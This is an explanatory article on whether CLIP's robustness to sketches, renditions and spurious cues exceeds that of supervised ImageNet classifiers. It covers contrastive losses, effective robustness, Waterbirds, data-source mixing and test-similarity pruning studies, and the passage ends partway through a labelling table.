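# Does CLIP behave like a supervised classifier? Unseen image styles and spurious correlations

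## CLIP, supervised classifiers and how their robustness is compared

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that learns to match images with text. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021. Other groups have since trained many more on public data, and the name now refers to the training method as well as OpenAI's models. Developers build CLIP into image generators and chatbots that accept pictures, because it turns an image into a list of numbers that they can compare directly with text.

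CLIP can also sort images into categories. Before 2021, this was mostly done by supervised classifiers, networks that learn from images people have labelled. Their accuracy was well known to fall, often badly, when the test images differed systematically from the training images, which researchers call a distribution shift. For example, a network that recognised bananas in ordinary photographs might miss them in a pencil drawing or on a bathroom floor. CLIP seemed largely free of this problem, and for several years many researchers assumed it was robust. Whether they were right depends on how the two kinds of model learn and what the robustness tests measure.

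### How a supervised classifier learns

The usual training set is a subset of ImageNet with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Labelling on this scale is expensive. More than 25,000 workers annotated the 14 million images in the full ImageNet collection, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model.

For an image $x$, the network computes one score $z_k(x)$ for each class $k$. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a batch of $N$ images with correct labels $y_i$ and $K$ classes is

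$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp z_{y_i}(x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp z_k(x_i)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right class. The loss is ln 1000, about 6.9, for a network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, and zero for one that always gives the right class a probability of 1.

The formula does not depend on how the network arrives at the right class. If nearly every training photograph of a canoe has water in it, a canoe score that rises with the amount of water will lower the loss, much as one based on the shape of the hull would.

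### How CLIP learns

CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well the image and text match. The training data are images from the web with the text that accompanied them, and nobody assigns the images to classes. OpenAI's models were trained on 400 million of these pairs.

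Take a batch of $N$ pairs and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, write the training loss as the mean of two halves, which in this notation gives

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right].$$

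The first term is small when image $i$ is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second is small when caption $i$ is closer to its own image than to the other images. The loss is called symmetric because it covers both directions. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss, and training adjusts it along with the model's other parameters. OpenAI trained CLIP to pick the right caption out of 32,768, so giving every caption the same probability produces a loss of ln 32,768, about 10.4.

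The first half of CLIP's loss is the supervised loss with captions in place of classes. A supervised classifier uses the same 1,000 classes throughout training, while CLIP gets a new set of captions with every batch. A caption can also contain far more information than a class label, such as the breed of a dog, the beach behind it, or the fact that the picture is a watercolour. Some captions may describe nothing visible in the image.

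### Classifying an image without training on the task

CLIP can classify images into categories chosen after training. The user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a …", and the text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. CLIP then predicts the class whose vector is closest to the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples for the task.

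Suppose the image is a photograph of a banana and the user supplies three classes. The similarity scores below are invented, and the temperature is 0.01.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Similarity divided by τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a banana | 0.29 | 29 | 95.3% |
| a photo of a lemon | 0.26 | 26 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a canoe | 0.17 | 17 | under 0.001% |

The probabilities come from the same exponential formula as in the loss. If a pencil sketch of a banana replaces the photograph and the scores become 0.23 for the banana, 0.24 for the lemon and 0.17 for the canoe, the output becomes "lemon", with a probability of 73%. Only the differences between the scores matter, and they can be small, which helps explain why the choice of words affects the output. OpenAI warned at the launch that zero-shot classifiers can be sensitive to phrasing and sometimes need trial and error.

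Crabbé and colleagues show that CLIP's text vectors, stacked into a matrix, can be treated as the last layer of an ordinary classifier. In use, CLIP and a supervised classifier therefore both consist of an image encoder followed by one linear layer. In zero-shot CLIP, the weights of that layer come from text. Researchers can also discard the text encoder and fit the last layer to labelled images, or retrain the image encoder as well (fine-tuning). Either step makes CLIP literally a supervised classifier, which is useful for comparisons.

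### The test sets

Most of the evidence on CLIP's robustness comes from a handful of image collections. All of them contain what *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls natural shifts, meaning that the images are unmodified, unlike photographs that researchers have blurred or covered with artificial noise. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial damage often failed to carry over to natural shifts.

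- ImageNet-V2 is a second ImageNet test set, which its makers collected by repeating the original procedure.
- ImageNet-A holds photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, got wrong.
- ImageNet-R holds renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings and cartoons.
- ImageNet-Sketch holds sketches of ImageNet objects.
- ObjectNet holds photographs of objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
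- DomainNet is a separate collection, with its own classes, in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, quick drawings and infographics.

ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet consist mainly of photographs, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist mainly of renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) classifies an image as natural if it keeps the fine texture of a photograph, and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified.

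### The comparison behind CLIP's reputation

When OpenAI's researchers introduced CLIP in 2021, they compared their best CLIP model with a supervised classifier that was equally accurate on ImageNet. The CLIP model was a ViT-L/14, a large encoder that cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide. The supervised classifier was a ResNet-101, a 101-layer network from the same family as the ResNet-50. Both classified 76.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, but their accuracy differed on the other test sets.

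| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |

These are very large differences, though the largest is partly an artefact. ImageNet-A contains only images that defeated a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so a close relative with the same training data was bound to do badly on it. Taori and colleagues had already seen the effect: models less accurate than the ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and accuracy climbs steeply only beyond that point. Without ImageNet-A, CLIP's average lead on the shifted sets shrinks from 41 points to 33, which is still enormous. (CLIP's score on ImageNet-R exceeds its score on ImageNet at least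 partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to choose from.)

Across a wider set of models and seven shifted test sets, OpenAI's researchers found that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. OpenAI's proposed explanation, which it called the cheating hypothesis, is that a supervised classifier learns patterns peculiar to ImageNet that stop working elsewhere, like a student who has revised only from past exam papers. Zero-shot CLIP has not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, so it has less chance to learn such patterns.

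To test the idea, the researchers kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and fitted a new last layer to the labelled ImageNet training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4%, and by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, a close copy of ImageNet. On the other four test sets in the table it fell, by 1.9 points for ImageNet-A, 2.8 for ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 for ObjectNet and 4.7 for ImageNet-R. Average accuracy under shift did not improve. The experiment supports the hypothesis for the last layer, but it doesn't explain why the encoder's features worked so well in the first place. The researchers named the size and variety of the training data and the use of language as other possible causes.

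OpenAI's researchers were also more cautious than CLIP's later reputation suggests. They noted that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading patterns if those patterns appear in both its web training images and the test images. They also reported that CLIP generalised poorly to images its training data did not cover. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, it reached 88% accuracy, against 99.75% for people. This result is hard to reconcile with a general ability to handle unfamiliar images. Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call this overlap between training and test domains "domain contamination".

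### Effective robustness

OpenAI could find a classifier with exactly the same ImageNet accuracy as its CLIP model. Usually no such match exists, and comparing raw accuracies is then misleading. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that drops from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate under shift, but its lead shrinks from ten points to one, so it seems wrong to call it more robust.

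Their remedy was to work out what accuracy under shift one should *expect*. They took 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness, and plotted accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on ImageNet. With both axes on a logit scale, where a proportion $p$ becomes $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the points fall close to a straight line. For ImageNet-V2 the fit is almost perfect. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that line,

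$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy that the line predicts.

Crabbé and colleagues fitted such a line to the average accuracy on the five shifted ImageNet sets listed above and got a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. They measured OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 75% on ImageNet and 72% on the shifted sets. The calculation runs as follows:

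1. The logit of 0.75 is ln 3, or 1.10.
2. The line gives 0.76 × 1.10 − 1.49 = −0.65.
3. Converted back from the logit scale, −0.65 is an accuracy of about 34%.
4. Effective robustness is 72 − 34 = 38 percentage points.

A supervised ResNet-101 scores 71% on ImageNet and 31% under shift. The line also predicts 31% under shift, so the model's effective robustness is about zero. Before CLIP, even the outliers had modest effective robustness. One outlier in the study by Taori and colleagues, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, had 2.1 points, measured on a different selection of shifts.

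Effective robustness can fall by more than accuracy on the shifted images does, as it did with fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the same ViT-L/14 reached 85% on ImageNet and 67% under shift. The line predicts 46% under shift at that ImageNet accuracy, so the model's effective robustness was 21 points, about 17 lower than before. Accuracy on the shifted images fell by only five points. The rest of the loss arose because the model's ImageNet accuracy improved, which raised the accuracy the line predicts under shift.

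Part of CLIP's advantage comes from the choice of ImageNet as the starting point. ImageNet is in-distribution for the 78 baseline models but somewhat out-of-distribution for zero-shot CLIP, which lowers CLIP's ImageNet score and raises its effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues point to 2023 work by Zhouxing Shi and others, who used a set of captioned Flickr photographs as a second reference alongside ImageNet. In that comparison, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest. This doesn't change the accuracies in OpenAI's table, but any claim that CLIP is more robust is relative to the reference data used.

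### Spurious cues and worst-group accuracy

Effective robustness compares average accuracy over whole test sets, and an average can hide failures on certain images. For example, water is a spurious cue for canoes because it appears with them in the training data but isn't part of them. A classifier that relies on water does well on most photographs of canoes but fails when the canoe is strapped to the roof of a car.

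Researchers expose this kind of failure by dividing the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and cue, and reporting the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, called worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset that became the standard test for it, Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Its two classes, waterbird and landbird, and two backgrounds, water and land, give four groups. Most training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land.

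A ResNet-50 trained on these images in the ordinary way got 97.3% of test images right on average and 60.0% right in the worst group. Stopping the training early lowered the average to 93.8% and the worst group's accuracy to 6.7%. Such a large drop in one group barely changes the average because of how researchers compute it. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes a common practice for Waterbirds of weighting each group by its share of the training set, which gives waterbirds on land a weight of about 1.2%.

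Zero-shot CLIP needs no Waterbirds training images, so if it relies on the backgrounds, it must have learned to from its web training data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) reported an early measurement of this for OpenAI's CLIP.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

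The unweighted mean accuracy across the four groups is 87.0%, and the worst-group accuracy is 70.1%. Accuracy on waterbirds is 18.2 points lower on land than on water, and accuracy on landbirds is 8.6 points lower on water than on land. Land backgrounds don't simply make birds harder to pick out, since landbirds do best on land. The two drops are what one would expect if the background itself pushes the result towards one class.

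The exact size of the effect is less certain. Ranasinghe and colleagues departed from the standard zero-shot procedure by comparing the text vectors with each location in the image, setting aside the locations that matched "background", and classifying the bird from what remained. They also report that the results vary substantially with the prompts. CLIP was more accurate on landbirds overall (a mean of 94.8%, against 79.2% for waterbirds), so some of its low accuracy in the worst group may come from a general bias towards "landbird" that other prompts might reduce. The difference between CLIP's 70.1% and the ResNet-50's 60.0% does not mean that CLIP is ten points better, because only the ResNet-50 had trained on the dataset's unbalanced mixture.

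Waterbirds is still used despite its flaws. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports average and worst-group accuracy on both the original dataset and a version with corrected labels. In the same experiments, changing the mix of bird species in the smallest group notably lowered worst-group accuracy for most of the competing training methods. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends on which images are in the group. Waterbirds images are also made by pasting birds onto scenery, so they differ from real photographs, which is one reason for later datasets such as CounterAnimal.

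### Two senses of the question

"Does CLIP behave like a supervised classifier?" can mean two things, and the answers need not agree.

A supervised classifier trained on photographs does poorly on styles it hasn't seen, such as sketches and paintings. CLIP does well on both, but its training data include them, so OpenAI's comparison doesn't show whether CLIP would do well without them. CLIP behaves like a supervised classifier in this sense if, when a style is missing from its training data, its accuracy on that style falls about as much as a supervised classifier's does.

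CLIP behaves like a supervised classifier in the other sense if it relies on spurious cues, which merely accompanied a class in its training data, and loses accuracy where they are absent or point to another class. This can happen even when the image style is familiar. For example, a model may misclassify an ordinary photograph of a familiar animal because the background is unusual for that animal. The Waterbirds figures suggest that CLIP relies on such cues to some extent. They cannot show whether it does so more or less than a supervised classifier would, or whether training on web captions leads a model to rely on different cues than training on ImageNet labels.

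## Early explanations of CLIP's robustness

OpenAI's comparison did not show why CLIP did so much better than an ImageNet classifier on sketches and unusual photographs. The cause could have been the number of training images, their source, the captions, the loss or the prompts. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tried to separate these possibilities and traced the advantage to the training images. Later work has supported that finding. Many researchers also concluded from CLIP's results that it could handle styles it had never seen, but that conclusion has not held up.

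### The same images with captions and with labels

The obvious way to test the role of language is to train two models on the same images, one with captions and the other with labels. In 2022 no suitable dataset existed, because ImageNet lacked captions and the large web collections lacked reliable labels. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) solved this by recovering the text that had originally accompanied ImageNet's photographs.

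Many of ImageNet's photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet listed the web address of every image. The researchers used these addresses to retrieve the title, description and tags of each Flickr photograph. They kept only images from the standard training set and dropped any whose text contained profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, a little over a third of the ImageNet training set. The captions are untidy. For example, a photograph with the label "payphone" has the title "A Phone Call at Night". Still, the class name appears somewhere in the text for 94% of the images.

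Fang and colleagues then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and captions, and trained the same encoder with an ordinary classification layer on the images and labels. CLIP reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the classifier reached 48.7%, so training on captions was less efficient. To compare robustness at similar accuracy, they also trained classifiers on random subsets of the images.

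| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

This CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet lies between that of the two smaller classifiers. If captions made a model robust, it should beat both of them on the shifted test sets. It beats both on ObjectNet, but it does worse than both on sketches and shows no advantage on the other two sets. OpenAI's CLIP models, by contrast, lie far above the line that all these models roughly follow.

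In one variation, the researchers replaced each caption with "A photo of a" and the class name, so that CLIP received the same information as the classifier. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly above the classifier's. When they did this with the whole ImageNet training set, CLIP reached 76.6%, about what a ResNet-50 normally achieves, and was no more robust than a classifier. CLIP's training method therefore gave much the same result as supervised training when both used the same images and the same information about them.

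460,000 captions may be too few for a model to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues froze the text encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions and trained a new image encoder to match it. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

The accuracies in these experiments are so low (2.7% on sketches) that differences in robustness would be hard to detect. The training images are also nearly all photographs, so the experiments can't show whether captions help a model trained on several styles. Later comparisons had mixed results. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found that, with the quantity and diversity of the data held equal, accurate models were less robust when trained on captions than when trained on labels. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025),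 which used DomainNet's several styles, found CLIP slightly more robust. Neither result comes close to explaining a 35-point lead on sketches.

### Ruling out size, prompts and the loss

Dataset size was the easiest explanation to rule out. Earlier work, including Taori et al., had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged. Size could therefore explain why CLIP was accurate, but not why it was more robust than its ImageNet accuracy implied.

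Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They changed the templates, the class names and the number of synonyms, and in some runs surrounded the class name with random words. Some prompts did increase effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Blending CLIP's output with random guesses has the same effect, because random guesses are right equally often on photographs and sketches. Mixing them in therefore narrows the accuracy gap between the two while lowering accuracy on both.

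Methods such as SimCLR use a contrastive loss like CLIP's on images alone, treating two altered copies of the same picture as the matching pair. The researchers tested several related methods trained on ImageNet and found little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation was the training images. To show that the right images could produce CLIP's robustness without CLIP's training method, the researchers used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP models trained on this set are more robust than ImageNet models. The researchers started with an encoder that another group had trained with SimCLR on the images alone. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions matched the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under distribution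 shift. A CLIP model trained on all the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift.

The experiment removes the language model but still relies on language, because the classifier's labels came from what people had written under their photographs. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was almost the only cause of CLIP's robustness. On this account, text matters because it provides supervision for images that nobody would have paid to label.

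This was progress, but "the training distribution" covers everything about the images, including their objects, places and styles. The researchers pointed to its diversity as the explanation. Because they had no experiment that varied diversity while holding the presence of sketches fixed, they could not tell whether CLIP was robust because it had trained on varied photographs or because it had trained on drawings.

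### What happens when data sources are mixed

If diverse training data made CLIP robust, combining images from different parts of the web should make it more so. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources: Flickr (YFCC), Reddit (RedCaps), Wikipedia (WIT), Shutterstock (stock images), and two broad collections of web images, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on each source separately, using between 5 and 15 million image-text pairs.

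The data source made no difference to robustness on ImageNet-V2 but a large difference on the other test sets, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the greatest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the other sources.

In hindsight, this pattern is a strong clue, because each source seems to have helped with the kind of image it contained. Shutterstock sells vector drawings and icons as well as photographs, whereas the Reddit forums in RedCaps contain mostly photographs, many presumably taken by amateurs in ordinary rooms, like those in ObjectNet. But Nguyen and colleagues compared the sources by caption length, image size and image shape, and did not count the drawings in each.

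Mixing sources produced less robust models than using the best single source. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION was more robust than one trained on 15 million pairs from YFCC, but less robust than one trained on 15 million from LAION. Changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly between the two. Models trained on all 30 million pairs fell on practically the same line as those trained on the half-and-half mixture of 15 million. A mixture of all six sources was also less robust on each shift than the best single source for that shift.

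Nguyen and colleagues also derived this behaviour mathematically for a simple case with two classes and a linear classifier. Each dataset has a direction $\theta$ along which its two classes differ, and a ratio $r$ of signal to noise. When the training set and the number of dimensions are both large, accuracy on a reference test set and on a shifted one are related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx \frac{r_{\text{shift}}\cos(\theta_{\text{shift}},\theta_{\text{train}})}{r_{\text{ref}}\cos(\theta_{\text{ref}},\theta_{\text{train}})}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}),$$

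where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and stretches the accuracy scale much as the logit does. The fraction is the slope of the line on which models fall. It depends on how well the training data's direction matches that of each test set. The number of training images does not appear, because it affects both accuracies in the same way and cancels out, so more data from the same source moves a model along its line without tilting the line. A mixture of two sources has a direction between theirs and hence a slope between theirs.

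Real CLIP models have many classes and are not linear, so the derivation illustrates the mechanism more than it explains the measurements. The experiments also used far fewer image-text pairs than OpenAI's 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this matters little, because CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same robustness trend as OpenAI's. If they are right, diversity in the sense of images from many places does not explain CLIP's robustness. For any particular shift, it is better to have more of the right images.

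### Measuring against more than ImageNet

All of these studies measured effective robustness from ImageNet accuracy. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this choice can make a model appear to have an advantage when it may have none.

On the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted, a model with 34% accuracy under shift has an effective robustness of zero if its ImageNet accuracy is 75%, but 9 points if its ImageNet accuracy is 63%. The model may score lower on ImageNet simply because it never trained on ImageNet.

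Shi and colleagues demonstrated the effect by changing the dataset used as the baseline. They plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on ImageNet for 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC. The CLIP models mostly lay higher, as in earlier studies. When the researchers plotted the same ImageNet-V2 results against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models mostly lay higher, so each group looked robust when the baseline was the dataset the other group was trained on.

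Their remedy was to predict accuracy under shift from both ordinary test sets at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on images from the other training source, the expected accuracy under shift is

$$\beta(x,y) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

where $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ are fitted weights. This replaces the line with a plane, and effective robustness is now the height above the plane.

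This requires labelled test images from YFCC and LAION, but the images in those datasets have only captions. The researchers searched the text for ImageNet class names and labelled an image if exactly one class matched. They then set aside 50 images for each class with at least 100 matches, which gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION. To fit the plane well, they trained over 100 models for each comparison, using fractions of each dataset and mixtures with ImageNet. The figures below are averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The ImageNet models start below zero because the baseline was fitted to all the models in the comparison.

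| Models | Effective robustness, ImageNet as only reference | Effective robustness, two references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, compared with YFCC | −1.57 points | 0.07 points |
| CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| ImageNet models, compared with LAION | −5.05 points | −0.02 points |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |

CLIP's lead over the ImageNet models falls from 4.2 points to 0.7 in the YFCC comparison and from 11 points to almost nothing in the LAION comparison. For a larger model that was not used in the fitting, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, the average lead falls from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it is still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

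Some of this shrinkage is automatic, because a plane has one more adjustable weight than a line and was fitted partly to the smaller CLIP models. But when the researchers fitted the plane without the models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, it still predicted those models' accuracy with an average error of 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch.

The zeros mean that one can predict CLIP's accuracy on sketches from its accuracy on two kinds of ordinary image. They don't show that CLIP is no better than a supervised classifier on sketches, because the way robustness is measured doesn't affect CLIP's raw accuracy. The images that are ordinary for LAION probably include many drawings, in which case a LAION test set already measures some of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch is supposed to test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the two reference sets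 resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted sets, and that the shifted sets may not be so unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale data. The method also requires knowledge of the training data, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's models, whose data are private.

### Removing look-alikes of the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) next asked whether CLIP did well on sketches and renditions because its training data, LAION, contained images very similar to the test images. If so, training without those images should lower CLIP's performance towards that of an ImageNet classifier.

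There was good reason to suspect that CLIP's robustness came from images in its training set, LAION, that resembled the test images. Researchers used the image encoder of an existing CLIP model to turn every training and test image into a vector, and took the cosine between two vectors to measure how alike the images were in content and style. CLIP classified about 35% of test sketches correctly when LAION held nothing similar, and up to 69% when it held a duplicate. This gap could arise because common objects are both easier to recognise and more often drawn, so the researchers also retrained CLIP after deleting 50, 100 or 150 million images. Deleting those most similar to the test set lowered accuracy far more than deleting images at random. In several cases, deleting the similar images improved accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers, so they weren't simply LAION's best images.

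Few test images had near-duplicates in the training data. The researchers counted a training image as a near-duplicate if its distance from a test image was below 0.05, which allows for small shifts and crops. LAION-400M had near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, or 3.1%, and ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of 18. Of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R, 297 had near-duplicates in LAION-400M and 104 in ImageNet's training set. Neither training set had near-duplicates of ObjectNet images. Even if CLIP classified all 1,553 sketches correctly only because of their near-duplicates, that would account for only about three percentage points of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

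The main experiment therefore used a much broader definition of "too similar", with ImageNet as the standard. It went as follows:

1. The researchers removed duplicates within LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images and barely changed CLIP's accuracy.
2. For each test image $t_i$, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set. Its similarity became the cut-off for that test image, $c_i = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t_i, x)$.
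3. They deleted every LAION image $x$ with $s(t_i, x) > c_i$ for any test image.
4. They added the ImageNet training images themselves, with captions of the form "a photo of a …", so that the closest remaining match to each test image was exactly as close as it is for an ImageNet classifier.
5. They trained a new CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, from scratch on what was left.

Suppose the ImageNet photograph most similar to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 (an invented figure). Pruning then removes every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch is above 0.6, which would include most good sketches of violins as well as copies of the test sketch. Before pruning, the closest match was in LAION rather than ImageNet for 97% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch and 87% of those in ImageNet-R, but for only 15% of those in ImageNet's own test set.

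The researchers repeated the procedure for each of six test sets and then for all six together.

| Test set | LAION images removed for this set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after pruning for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
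| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |

The first two accuracy columns differ by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.4 on ImageNet-R, and less than half a point on the other sets. Pruning for all six sets removed 12.4 million images, about 6% of the training set, and lowered accuracy slightly more on both rendition sets. The results were similar without step 4.

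Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared the pruned CLIP model's 44.8% accuracy on sketches with the roughly 14% that the ImageNet line predicts for a model of this kind. The objection raised by Shi and others applies to this 30-point difference, because it uses ImageNet as the only reference. But the raw accuracies also suggest that the pruned model was more robust. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet alone scored 77.2% on ImageNet and 27.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the pruned CLIP model was 17 points better on sketches despite being worse on photographs. The researchers concluded that look-alikes contributed to CLIP's robustness but were not the main cause, and that CLIP had used the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better.

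*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) took up that conclusion, citing CLIP's robustness after pruning as an indication that it learns "generalizable representations" rather than merely benefiting from training images that resemble the test set.

### What the pruning left in place

The similarity measure may be a weakness, because it relied on a CLIP model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not guarantee that it found every look-alike, though a larger CLIP model produced similar rankings. A more serious problem is that the pruning equalised only the similarity of the single closest match to each test image. After the pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still contained 8.9 million images whose similarity to some test sketch was within 10% of the cut-off, while ImageNet's training set contained 131,000 such images. The closest training image was therefore equally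 similar for the pruned CLIP model and an ImageNet classifier, but CLIP had far more images that were almost as similar. The researchers expected these images to have a large influence on CLIP's accuracy.

Many of the remaining images were surely sketches. The procedure deletes a sketch of a dog if it resembles a test sketch of a dog more than any ImageNet photograph does. It can leave in sketches of things that aren't in the test set, or of a dog in an unusual pose. A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, largely the same team, returned to the pruned data and found that at least 6.4% of the images, some 12 million, were still renditions. A model trained on this data can learn what pencil lines and flat colours look like from renditions of other subjects, which an ImageNet classifier has almost no opportunity to do.

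The researchers noted this limit in 2023 and explained why they had not gone further. Removing a whole style requires a definition of the style, then a classifier that recognises it almost without error in hundreds of millions of images. They asked, for example, whether a tattoo counts as a sketch, or whether a photograph of a mug with a small drawing on it does. They also left open whether CLIP could infer what a sketched dog looks like from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. Nobody had yet trained CLIP at this scale on photographs alone and then tested it on sketches.

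## Training CLIP on photographs only

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted about 200 million LAION images by style and trained CLIP models on the photographs alone. These models were about as accurate on photographs as models trained on equally large random samples of LAION, but less than half as accurate on sketches, paintings and clip art. The researchers presented this as a direct challenge to the conclusion that much of the same team had drawn from the pruning experiment a year earlier.

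### What counts as a photograph

The researchers wrote a labelling handbook that separates natural images from renditions by their texture. They chose texture partly because image classifiers tend to rely heavily on it, while people can recognise an object from a few lines. A third label, "ambiguous", covers images with elements of both or of neither.

| Label | Examples from the handbook |
|---|---|
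| Natural | Photographs, detailed computer renders, photographs with a watermark, grainy pictures that keep their texture, realistic book covers |
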